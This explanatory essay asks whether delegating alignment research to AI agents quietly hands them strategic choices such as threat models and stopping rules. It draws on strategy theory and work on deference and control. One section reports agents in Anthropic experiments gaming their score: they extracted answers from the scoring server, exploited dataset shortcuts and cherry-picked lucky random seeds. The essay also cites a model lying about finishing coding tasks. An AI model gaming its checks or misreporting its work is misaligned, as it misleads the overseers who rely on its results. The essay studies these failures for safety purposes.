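# Hidden Strategic Choices in Alignment Research Delegated to AI

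## The plan to delegate research labor and keep strategy with humans

Alignment research studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment concerns a system's aims, which are separate from its skill and its morals. An aligned system can be too weak to finish the job. Transformer's news article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of a system aligned with a ruthless scammer, for whom it runs a massive phishing operation.

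Alignment research exists mostly because of a worry about later, stronger AI systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warns that AI much smarter than people could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction, and that nobody has a method for steering it. The usual training methods depend on people judging whether an AI's behavior is good, which they won't be able to do reliably once the AI is far more capable than they are.

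Much of the daily work is like ordinary experimental science. Researchers write tests for dishonesty, try to provoke a model into bad behavior (red teaming), or study its internal computations to learn how it reaches an answer (interpretability). Some build toy settings in which misbehavior is easy to produce and study in real models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* calls these "model organisms", a reference to the fruit flies used in biology labs. Other work is conceptual. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the two kinds of work in a 2025 essay on automating the field. Experiments may not settle how a system smarter than any existing one might behave. The main check on an answer is then that other people think hard about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak check.

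### Why developers want AI to do the research

Few people do this work. By Transformer's estimate, about 100 researchers were thinking full-time about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025. Meanwhile, AI companies are using AI to speed up AI development. Carlsmith fears that if AI labor accelerates capabilities while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor, humans will run out of time.

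Carlsmith also gives an argument for automation that doesn't rest on speed. He considers first building an "alignment MVP" (after "minimum viable product"), an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence using only human labor, they could build the MVP too. They might also be able to build the MVP but need its help to build the superintelligence. The route through automation is therefore at least as feasible as the route without it. The argument doesn't show that either route is feasible, and Carlsmith spends most of the essay on ways the automated one could fail.

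An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human input. Here, an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Automated alignment researchers already exist in a limited form. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents that search the literature, propose a training method and try it on a model. The agents then hill-climb, which means they repeatedly change the method and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score.

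Developers who want such agents usually add that people will keep making the important decisions. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist describe the company's plan (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They expect AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and iterate on alignment alongside the company's researchers, and they write that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing." Delegating research labor, in this sense, means having AI systems do research work while humans keep the decisions about goals, priorities and release. The decisions that matter most here are strategic, meaning that they guide many later choices and affect the outcome the whole program exists to secure.

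### How the work would divide

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed public sketch of this division of labor. It models AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent 0 and its human colleagues do the research needed to align Agent 1. If the results look good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps research Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. At each step, people delegate a larger share of the work. The hope is that the gap between one agent and the next stays small enough for the older agent to handle the research.

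What has to come out of each round is an overall safety assessment, a combined judgment, from all the available evidence, of how likely the next agent is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues take "safe" here to mean "not scheming" and write the assessment as a probability:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Some writers use the word only for a system that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. The first definition is wider, but it still excludes a model that occasionally cheats on a coding test. The safety assessment of an agent has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so about 95% of the agents given a 95% chance of being safe should turn out safe. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research itself, someone also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well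 enough to assess the next agent.

To gather evidence for the assessment, researchers design tests based on threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm. A researcher worried that an AI will sabotage safety research will give it chances to do so and watch what it does, while one worried that an AI will manipulate its users will read long conversations. Neither test provides much evidence about the other danger.

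No test measures alignment itself. A developer can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so researchers measure proxies instead, such as a score on an honesty benchmark, a reading from a probe of the model's internals, or a result from a weaker and safer model. Even Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), an upbeat announcement of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, concedes that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging. Benchmarks for particular failures are easier to obtain, but someone still has to decide how much a good score on them implies about the deployed system.

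That decision is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues take the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can check whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. Fuzzy tasks are harder to supervise when human judgment about them is systematically flawed, as it is in much of research. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's relativity forced them to drop it.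 They had time to correct the mistake, but an alignment program that wrongly declares an agent safe may deploy it before anyone notices.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, agents do fairly open-ended tasks, such as optimizing against alignment metrics, generating test environments and monitoring other models for bad behavior. Humans set the targets and the high-level research directions. They also put together the overall safety assessment, which at this stage might be a large body of experiments in which a model behaves well across many settings, along with some evidence about its internals. Humans must ask whether the results would hold outside the experiments, and whether a model has improved or has only become better at the metric.

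Later, the agents invent new research paradigms and their metrics. They propose directions within those paradigms and write more of the safety assessments, which gradually come to use concepts and structures unfamiliar to people. Humans evaluate what the agents produce, steer at a high level and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role to a funding body's when it judges the results of a research grant.

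The comparison is useful because a funding body has real but limited power. It can refuse money, but it mostly chooses among projects that applicants thought of, and it learns how the work went from their reports. At the early stage, "humans keep the strategy" means that people decide where the research goes. By the later stage, it means that they choose among directions the agents have proposed, using evidence the agents have gathered and measures the agents may have devised. Plans that promise human direction rarely specify which kind they mean.

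Even in the early stage, tasks that look well defined contain many judgment calls about details, as Bowkis and colleagues note. An agent that does automated red teaming has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret what the model did there, and how to present the results. These small decisions affect the bigger judgments people make afterwards, such as whether an experiment was valid.

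### Deference, full and partial

People defer to an agent when they use its answer to a question like that without an independent check that could catch its errors. The most careful treatment of the idea is *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Greenblatt uses "deferring to AIs" more broadly, to mean that AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, manage risks from outside the project and make the strategic decisions.

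Full deference in this sense has two components, each of which can vary continuously. The first is how much stays safe if the AI turns out to be untrustworthy. Greenblatt calls this kind of safety control, meaning precautions that hold up even if the AI is working against its developers. Full deference includes no control, so a badly misaligned AI would mean disaster. The second component is how much people use the AI's work and take it on trust. Under full deference, they use it for everything and take all of it on trust.

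A company can restrict what an AI does and still defer to its conclusions. For example, it might run an agent inside a locked-down computer system and monitor every action, but accept its conclusion about which of two safety techniques is better because nobody on staff can check it. The agent can't easily break anything in that system, but if its conclusion is wrong, the company will act on the error. Greenblatt allows for this case in a footnote, where deferring on a task covers the final output while people still enforce security limits on what the AI does along the way.

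Partial deference falls between full control and full deference. A developer might have weak control, enough to guard against some kinds of misalignment but not the worst, and defer to AI in a few hard-to-check areas while people do the work in others. Or it might defer task by task. Greenblatt expects task-by-task deference to matter well before full deference does. That seems right, and this form is the most relevant to the plans described above, since no developer is likely to start trusting an AI with everything at once.

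Greenblatt suggests that if AIs were safe to defer to on everything except making good strategic choices, humans might be able to make those choices until later AIs could be trusted with them too. These choices include how to prioritize among alignment work, capabilities work and outside dangers, and when to build a more capable system. He expects human thinking to become very uncompetitive with AI thinking, and wants to move to full deference once the AIs are good enough to keep improving their successors' alignment and judgment. People would still keep control over long-run questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed. Greenblatt is also unsure how much the temporary arrangement would help, and doubts in a footnote that withholding the highest-level strategic decisions makes the requirements on the AI notably lower.

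### From the 2023 plan to late 2026

The idea of handing alignment research to AI predates agents that can do any of it. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) listed "training AI systems to do alignment research" as its third pillar, after training on human feedback and training AI to help people evaluate other AI. In July 2023 the company made it the main goal of a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, and gave itself four years to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. That month, in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the plan as training the automated researcher, then asking it to figure out how to align superintelligence.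 In that description the AI gets the whole problem, and it is hard to see which part of the strategy humans would keep. The team later collapsed and Leike moved to Anthropic, where, Transformer reports, he still hopes for a model that people would trust more than themselves to do this research well.

OpenAI has since set nearer targets. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, the researcher, unlike the intern, could set its own research questions. If so, OpenAI would be delegating some choice of direction as well as labor.

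Agents do a large and growing part of the labor. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In a November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

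People still seem to supply most of the ideas. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff saw the work behind the company's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Safety researchers credited humans with all of the core ideas. Staff also thought they were still better than the agents at picking promising directions, though one researcher who thought so was not at all confident that the advantage would last. These accounts call for some caution because the staff were judging their own importance, but the findings at Anthropic are similar. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and found the company's models improving about twice as fast as a year before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed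 up its own development?*, METR found that humans remained in control and that much of the speedup came from researchers using AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

In the September report, OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This is the division of work one would expect from its 2026 plan. The company also sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which splits AI research into six phases. The first, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text and code that the agents produced.

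That evidence is weaker than it looks. Output volume is a poor measure of decisions, since an experiment that takes thousands of lines of code to run can be chosen in one sentence. Sorting work by phase can also miss decisions. When a red-teaming agent settles which behaviors to look for, it does so while building or running a test, and the choice may never be counted under "Decide". An agent could therefore shape much of a research program while doing almost no planning by the company's figures. People at OpenAI and Anthropic do hold the formal power to set priorities and to stop work. But if agents make some of the strategic choices while doing the labor, humans may not be keeping the strategy as the plan describes.

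## Why a choice about research can be a strategic decision

Agents that do research make some choices that nobody explicitly gave them. If any of those choices are strategic, humans have handed over part of the strategy along with the labor. The argument that this happens has five steps, in which the "principal" is the person or organization for whom the agent works:

1. Some choices guide many other choices and bear on the final outcome.
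2. In alignment research, the choice of a research direction, a threat model or a stopping rule (the criterion by which work on a problem ends and the problem counts as solved) is of this kind.
3. Whoever does the research makes some of these choices.
4. Where no check could catch an error in such a choice, the principal has deferred to whoever made it.
5. So delegating research labor can already be partial deference.

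Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form. Premise 1 comes from the economics of business strategy, mainly Eric Van den Steen's *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2013). The closest support for premise 2 is in the work of Bowkis and colleagues and in David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), neither of which uses a formal definition of strategy. Premise 3 rests on what Bowkis and colleagues write about judgment calls within research tasks. Premise 4 applies the definition of deference to a single choice, much as Greenblatt applies it to single tasks. The combined argument and its conclusion are a reconstruction from these sources.

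The word "can" is in step 5 because premises 1 to 3 don't establish whether people could check the choices an agent makes. If people could check all of them, an agent might make any number of strategic choices without anyone deferring to it. How well human review checks these choices is a separate question.

### What makes a decision strategic

Van den Steen, an economist at Harvard Business School, defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices." The journal version of *A Formal Theory of Strategy* has "guide (or force)" instead of "guide".

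The theory concerns a group of people working on one project, each of whom makes one choice. The project's revenue is

Π = Σ αₖIₖ + Σ γₖₗIₖₗ

Here Iₖ is 1 if choice k is right on its own terms and 0 otherwise, and Iₖₗ is 1 if choices k and l fit together and 0 otherwise. The weights α and γ measure how much each of these matters. People learn about their own choice but know little about anyone else's, so each may choose sensibly and the choices may still clash. A strategist can prevent this by looking into a few choices ahead of time and announcing them, so that everyone else can fit their choices to those.

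On Van den Steen's account, a decision can be very important without being strategic. In his example, an airline's decision about whether to hedge its fuel costs has a huge effect on profits but usually guides no other decision. Similarly, a technical choice deep in a product's design can determine whether a company succeeds without being strategic. Premise 1 therefore combines two conditions. The first, from Van den Steen, is that a strategic choice guides other choices. The second, which the reconstruction adds, is that it affects the final outcome. This excludes choices such as a shared file format, which shapes everyone's work but makes no difference to safety.

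Being hard to reverse does not make a decision strategic. In Van den Steen's model, making a decision irreversible gives more strategic weight to the decisions that interact strongly with it. Around 1985, the brewing company Coors had to decide whether to build a large brewery on the US East Coast, which made sense only if Coors meant to sell nationally. The brewery was the irreversible decision, but Van den Steen argues that the choice between a regional and a national business should have guided it. Releasing an AI system looks a lot like building the brewery. The release gets attention because it is hard to undo, but the judgment that the system is safe enough ought to guide it. A developer that kept the release decision and delegated that judgment would resemble a Coors board that decided whether to build the brewery but delegated the choice between a regional and a national business.

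A choice can guide other choices even when nobody has good grounds for it. Van den Steen considers a strategist who can't investigate anything but commits to a choice anyway, which he calls a strategy bet. Other people can fit their work to the bet, and their choices then go well together but match the outside world no better than chance. Consistent results therefore aren't necessarily a sign of sound research. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. A reader who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be badly overconfident. In Van den Steen's terms, the shared theory is a choice that the other choices fit, and it may have been a bet.

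*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) also links a decision's strategic status to its dependence on other decisions, including those made at the same time, those made by other actors and those made later. *Special Issue Introduction*, by the same three researchers (2018), summarizes a classification by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that separates whether a decision is called strategic from whether it is strategic. A "hidden" decision is a single choice that is strategic although nobody labels it so, and a "process-driven" decision is a repeated choice of the same kind. Most of the choices in premise 3 would belong to these two groups. For example, an agent that decides what to measure each time it builds a test makes a process-driven decision if later research depends on what it chooses.

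### An AI in the strategist's role

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, took over Van den Steen's definition and asked what would follow if the strategist were an AI. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, calls this a thought experiment and admits that it relies on a caricature of AI as strong on data and weak on intuition. The AI can affect a decision in two ways. With control, it makes the decision itself. With influence, it only announces a recommendation, and a human decides whether to follow it. Under influence, the probability that the human makes the right choice is

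ρνₛ + (1 − ρ)νₚ

where ρ is the probability that the human follows the recommendation, νₛ is the probability that the AI's view is right, and νₚ is the same probability for the human's own view. Gans finds that formal control adds less as ρ rises. It adds nothing when people always follow the AI and are as confident as it is. An AI whose advice everyone takes doesn't need authority to set the strategy.

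The formula also applies to bad advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would choose the right threat model 70% of the time and an AI would choose it 50% of the time. If the researcher follows the AI 90% of the time, the chance of a right choice is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 52%. The researcher still formally makes the decision, but the advice has lowered the chance of getting it right from 70% to 52%.

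Gans would probably expect this to be rare, because he assumes that people agree with an AI mostly where it can show good results from plenty of data. He expects them to be skeptical where a decision depends on judgment. Many decisions in alignment research depend on judgment, so skepticism might protect it. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval favors research that looks right to human judges, whether or not it is right. That could raise ρ without raising νₛ, and Gans's model doesn't include this effect.

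The AI in Gans's model also differs from a research agent because it investigates a choice and announces it as strategy, whereas a research agent may pick a benchmark and start work without announcing the choice. Extending the result to such an agent assumes that an unannounced choice can guide people too, through the results they later read. That seems plausible, but Gans doesn't show it.

### Direction, threat model and stopping rule

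Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research as one of the important tasks that people supervise badly. This includes judging whether each research direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Africa puts choosing directions and updating threat models under "strategic judgment", but he treats judging what evidence would be enough to show that a model isn't scheming as part of turning a vague concern into a precise question. By Van den Steen's test, that judgment still looks strategic, because the evidence required determines which experiments people run and when they move on to another problem.

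Africa's essay also gives reasons to doubt premise 3. In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified alignment work within 6 to 12 months, but he saw no prospect of it replacing human judgment about directions and definitions within 18 months. An AI might propose 20 ways of making a concern precise, and a person would choose among them. If research divides that neatly, agents can do the labor and leave the strategic choices to people.

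His own example suggests that it may not. One task on his list is to define "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model pretending to share its developers' aims) precisely enough that someone could write a test for it and trust that the test measures the right thing. A person who had done that would have finished a good part of the research. Someone who gives the agent a shorter description leaves it to work out the rest of the definition and to make the smaller judgment calls that Bowkis and colleagues find in red teaming. Premise 3 is therefore most convincing when instructions are brief, and it would fail for an agent that received a complete specification and did nothing beyond it.

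### An instruction to reduce deception

Suppose a lab tells an agent to "reduce deception in this model". The instruction sets a general direction, which rules out topics such as bioweapons, but most of the guidance has to come from later choices. Van den Steen thinks that goals such as "maximize shareholder value" are poor strategic choices because everyone already expects them. The same reasoning applies here, since a safety team would have opposed deception anyway.

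The agent must first define deception. The definition could cover only false statements, or also misleading omissions and claims to have finished work that the model never did. Suppose the agent chooses false answers to factual questions, because a program can score those easily. The training data will then consist of questions with known answers, the grading program will compare the model's answers with the right ones, and the final test will use new questions of the same type. These choices are reasonable given the definition, but a different definition would have changed them all.

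The definition also implies a threat model in which a model misinforms someone who asks it a question, and this excludes other kinds of deception. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI that its earlier model GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The agent could nearly eliminate false answers without affecting that behavior. It would also learn little about whether the model would deceive its overseers to protect a hidden objective, the possibility that an overall safety assessment is supposed to address.

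The agent has to decide when to stop working on a method. Suppose the rate of false answers falls from 20% to 2% and stays there, so the agent reports the method as a success. It could instead have set a harder test by requiring the model to improve on a form of deception absent from the training data. This choice matters because people who believe the method works may move researchers and computing power to other problems and count the result as evidence that the model is safe.

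Many of the agent's other choices, such as its batch size and file names, hardly affect later work. They can still do damage. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. That mistake could ruin the experiment, but it is an error in carrying out the work and has little to do with strategy.

Whether the lab has deferred to the agent on a choice depends on what the lab could notice. If a manager asks why the agent's definition leaves out false claims of finished work, and can judge the answer, the lab has checked that choice. If the write-up never mentions other definitions and nobody thinks of them, the lab has deferred to the agent's definition.

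### Keeping only the highest-level decisions

A lab might accept all this and still hope to be safe by having people make the biggest decisions, with AIs advising on them. In the Redwood Research essay's footnote mentioned earlier, Greenblatt doubts that this would much lower the requirements for alignment, epistemics and elicitation. Epistemics here means how well the AIs form beliefs, especially where the world gives them little feedback. Elicitation means getting them to apply the abilities they have.

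Greenblatt gives no reason in the footnote, but the rest of his essay suggests one. The AIs would still have to align their successors, deal with dangers from other AI projects and find ways to buy time. Much of this work is hard to check and needs good judgment. The AIs must be trustworthy enough for the hardest work they still do, so removing one hard task may change little about how trustworthy they need to be. Greenblatt also considers having humans split the AIs' broad mandate into subtasks. He thinks the subtasks would have to stay very large for this to work about as well, and he calls the result partial deference close to full deference.

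A choice about research can also be strategic because it can affect the advice AIs give humans on strategic decisions. For example, a human might have to decide whether to build a more capable system now or spend three more months on alignment. The human might rely on the AIs' estimates of how well current alignment methods will carry over to the new system, how far behind the nearest rival is, and what the three months would achieve. A bias in those estimates would directly affect the decision, even though the human makes it. To advise safely, the AIs need to be honest and well calibrated about almost everything they would have to understand to decide for themselves.

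The doubt is compatible with Greenblatt's suggestion that humans could make the strategic choices for a while, with some loss of competitiveness, provided the AIs' weakness is narrow. If an AI does honest, competent research but sets poor priorities, people can set the priorities themselves. That doesn't help if they have no way to trust the research, though keeping the final decision still has some value because they can refuse to go ahead. Greenblatt's doubt is about AIs that do nearly all the work, and it applies much less to agents doing short tasks whose results people can check.

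### Whether every choice becomes strategic

Every choice guides some other choice, if only slightly. For example, the font of a chart affects the size of its labels. If "strategic" covered everything an agent does, we would learn nothing from finding that agents make strategic choices.

Van den Steen avoids this by making "strategic" a matter of degree. A decision is strategic to the extent that a strategist following the best strategy would be likely to investigate or announce it. That likelihood rises with the number and strength of the decision's links to other decisions, and a decision with no links is never strategic. It also rises with how long the decision will stand, so a definition of deception that a team uses for a year is far more strategic than a prompt that an agent will rewrite tomorrow.

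Only a few choices need to have much influence on a project. In one of Van den Steen's examples, a project involves 1,000 choices that all depend on one another, and making two choices fit together is worth five times as much as getting one right by itself. If investigating took no effort, announcing six or seven choices would usually be enough to get the best possible result. If everyone cared about the whole project rather than their own part, one choice would be enough.

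So the triviality objection fails as a claim about all choices, but it is stronger as a complaint that the strategic ones are hard to find. Van den Steen's strategist knows from the start how much each choice and each link matters, which a research manager usually doesn't. And because the 1,000 choices are all alike, no one can identify the six or seven strategic ones beforehand. They guide the rest because someone settled them first. Research sometimes works this way too, as when a benchmark becomes standard because an early paper happened to use it. An agent's minor choice could become strategic months later, once other work depends on it, and a manager who sorted the tasks at the outset would miss that.

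### The comparison with junior staff

Managers have long delegated choices like these. A research lead who asks a new hire to reduce deception in a model also leaves the new hire to decide what counts as deception, which threat model to use and when to stop. Few people would call this deferring to the new hire, and fewer would find it alarming.

Part of this objection is right. If the lead can't catch a mistake in the new hire's definition of deception, the lead has deferred to the new hire on that definition, so premise 4 applies to people as much as to AI. Such deference is ordinary and often sensible. The argument shows only that delegating labor can involve deference. Whether the deference is reasonable depends on what the principal knows about whoever does the work.

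Accountability is probably the least important difference between the two cases. A researcher who makes a bad mistake has to explain it to colleagues and may lose their job, while an agent has no career to protect. But that threat mainly discourages carelessness and bad faith, and a narrow definition of deception may be an honest mistake. The penalty also comes only after the mistake is found, which may be too late if the system is already in use. The people who run the agent can also still answer for its work.

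Track records matter more when the work itself is hard to check. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. A lead who can't fully check a new hire's work still knows something about the process, such as the person's training and how similar people have done. Greenblatt thinks trial tasks work decently for judging people who aren't trying to game them, but that humans know much less about how abilities and habits vary among AIs than among people.

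This difference may shrink, because a lab can give an agent thousands of trial tasks, which it can't do with an employee. But fuzzy tasks are hard to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) used 92 pairs of safety research proposals to test whether models could pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. A high score would show that a model shares those researchers' taste, which is weaker evidence than a record of being right.

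The best reply to the objection is that AI agents may be more likely than people to all make the same mistake. Suppose that each of ten researchers has a 10% chance of overlooking some important form of deception. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten overlooked it would be one in ten billion. If the ten were instead copies of a model that always made the same choice, the chance would be 10%. In practice, researchers' errors are far from independent, as the long acceptance of the aether showed, and copies of a model don't always agree. Still, Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be more correlated than people's because agents share weights and training data. They also expect some of those errors to be unlike human ones, so a reviewer used to correcting junior colleagues might not know where to look.

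This reply applies when a lab gives the same kind of choice to many copies of one model, as the plans for automated research propose. It has little bearing on how a single agent compares with a single new hire. In a team of people, someone may object to a colleague's definition of deception without anyone planning it. A lab that relies on copies would have to arrange for that disagreement, perhaps by using models from several developers, though models trained on much the same text could still overlook the same problem.

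## Choices left to the AI when humans fix the target

Strategy is most likely to stay with humans when they pick the problem and write the program that scores solutions, and agents only search for whatever scores highest. Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 come close to this arrangement. In April, nine agents worked on a single problem scored by a single number. In August, other agents worked on ten kinds of misbehavior, each with its own set of benchmarks. Both experiments succeeded by their own measures, and Anthropic published enough detail to show which choices the agents still made.

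### One problem and one number

The April problem was weak-to-strong supervision, a small version of the problem of training AI systems more capable than the people who judge them. A weak model stands in for the people. It labels training examples, often wrongly, and the task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

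PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after it learns from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher scores 60% on a test, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is then 15/20, or 0.75.

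People chose the problem, the score, both models and the data. The data covered three tasks, which were predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, telling whether a math answer is right, and telling whether a program works. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. The nine agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days, which took about 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

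The researchers set the problem and the scoring, and the agents made almost every other choice. The agents came up with hypotheses, ran small experiments to see whether an idea deserved a full training run, and decided which of the other agents' findings to build on. When the researchers prescribed a workflow during development, the results got worse. The researchers also report that the agents succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail. A lab whose staff chose every direction would probably have ruled some of these out.

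It is less clear how well the methods work outside the experiment. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the best method from the chat task reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The runner-up reached 0.75 on math but made the code results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, but the half-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they set this trial up badly, since they used only a crude way of reading the model's preferences. Still, Anthropic concedes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given. People had picked small models partly because experiments on them run fast, and that choice affected what kind of method the agents could find.

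### Shortcuts that nobody foresaw

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the math task, the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher and choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that make each training run slightly different), kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

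None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that used such hacks. The researchers didn't defer to the agents on these because they knew what a real solution should look like and could recognize a fake when they saw one. They were less well protected against shortcuts they hadn't noticed. A common safeguard is to test on data that differ from the training data, but some of the dataset tricks for math and coding passed that test too. This is partly why Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat data alone and used the other two tasks to check the results. People fixed the target after seeing what agents did with other targets.

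### Ten failures and their benchmarks

The agents in the August experiment by Chen and colleagues tried to fix one alignment failure at a time by changing how a small open model was trained. The failures included sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training), and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants). People had defined each failure as a specific behavior. Deception, for example, meant that a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false.

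People also chose three to five benchmarks for each failure, after reading about 25 examples from each candidate benchmark and 25 responses to it. For every benchmark, the scoring program worked out what share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had covered. It then combined the shares c₁ to cₙ with a geometric mean:

Score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that covers 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. If it makes no progress on the third, its geometric mean is zero. Scoring by the geometric mean therefore pushed the agents toward methods that worked on everything the benchmarks measured.

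Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. In the first version of the paper that Anthropic released, the best methods covered from 26% of the distance (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

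In a trial closer to real use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect combined audit score on the ten failures. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. The agent could change only the training data, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

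The two experiments divided the choices as follows.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People fixed | The problem, both models, the data, the score and, for one team, a rough direction for each agent | The ten failures, the models, the benchmarks, the scoring formula, the rules on data and the training budget |
| Agents chose | Hypotheses, experiments, methods, and which findings to share and build on | Which earlier work to survey, the training method and data, which methods to extend and which to drop |

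AI also did some of the measuring in August. AI judges graded free-form answers on some benchmarks, and an AI monitor had to approve each method's code before training. The researchers then audited the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor talks with the model being tested. People wrote the instructions for these audits, but the auditor invented the scenarios.

### Why directions helped in April and human ideas did not in August

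Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the first team got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, while agents in the second team got none. The first team improved faster and finished with a higher score, although the second still reached almost three times the human score.

Variety seems to have made the difference. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, and the researchers measured how widely the ideas were spread with Shannon entropy,

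H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i. Entropy is zero when all the ideas belong to one family and highest when every family is equally common. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. With directions, they stayed spread out.

In August, 30 runs that each started from a human idea performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The 30 human ideas came from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea.

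The human ideas in that comparison could not have led the agents in a team to try different approaches, because all five got the same idea. In a separate test on jailbreaks, which Anthropic describes in an appendix, some teams had a different idea for each agent. These teams began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, versus 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, every kind of team was near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, and the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

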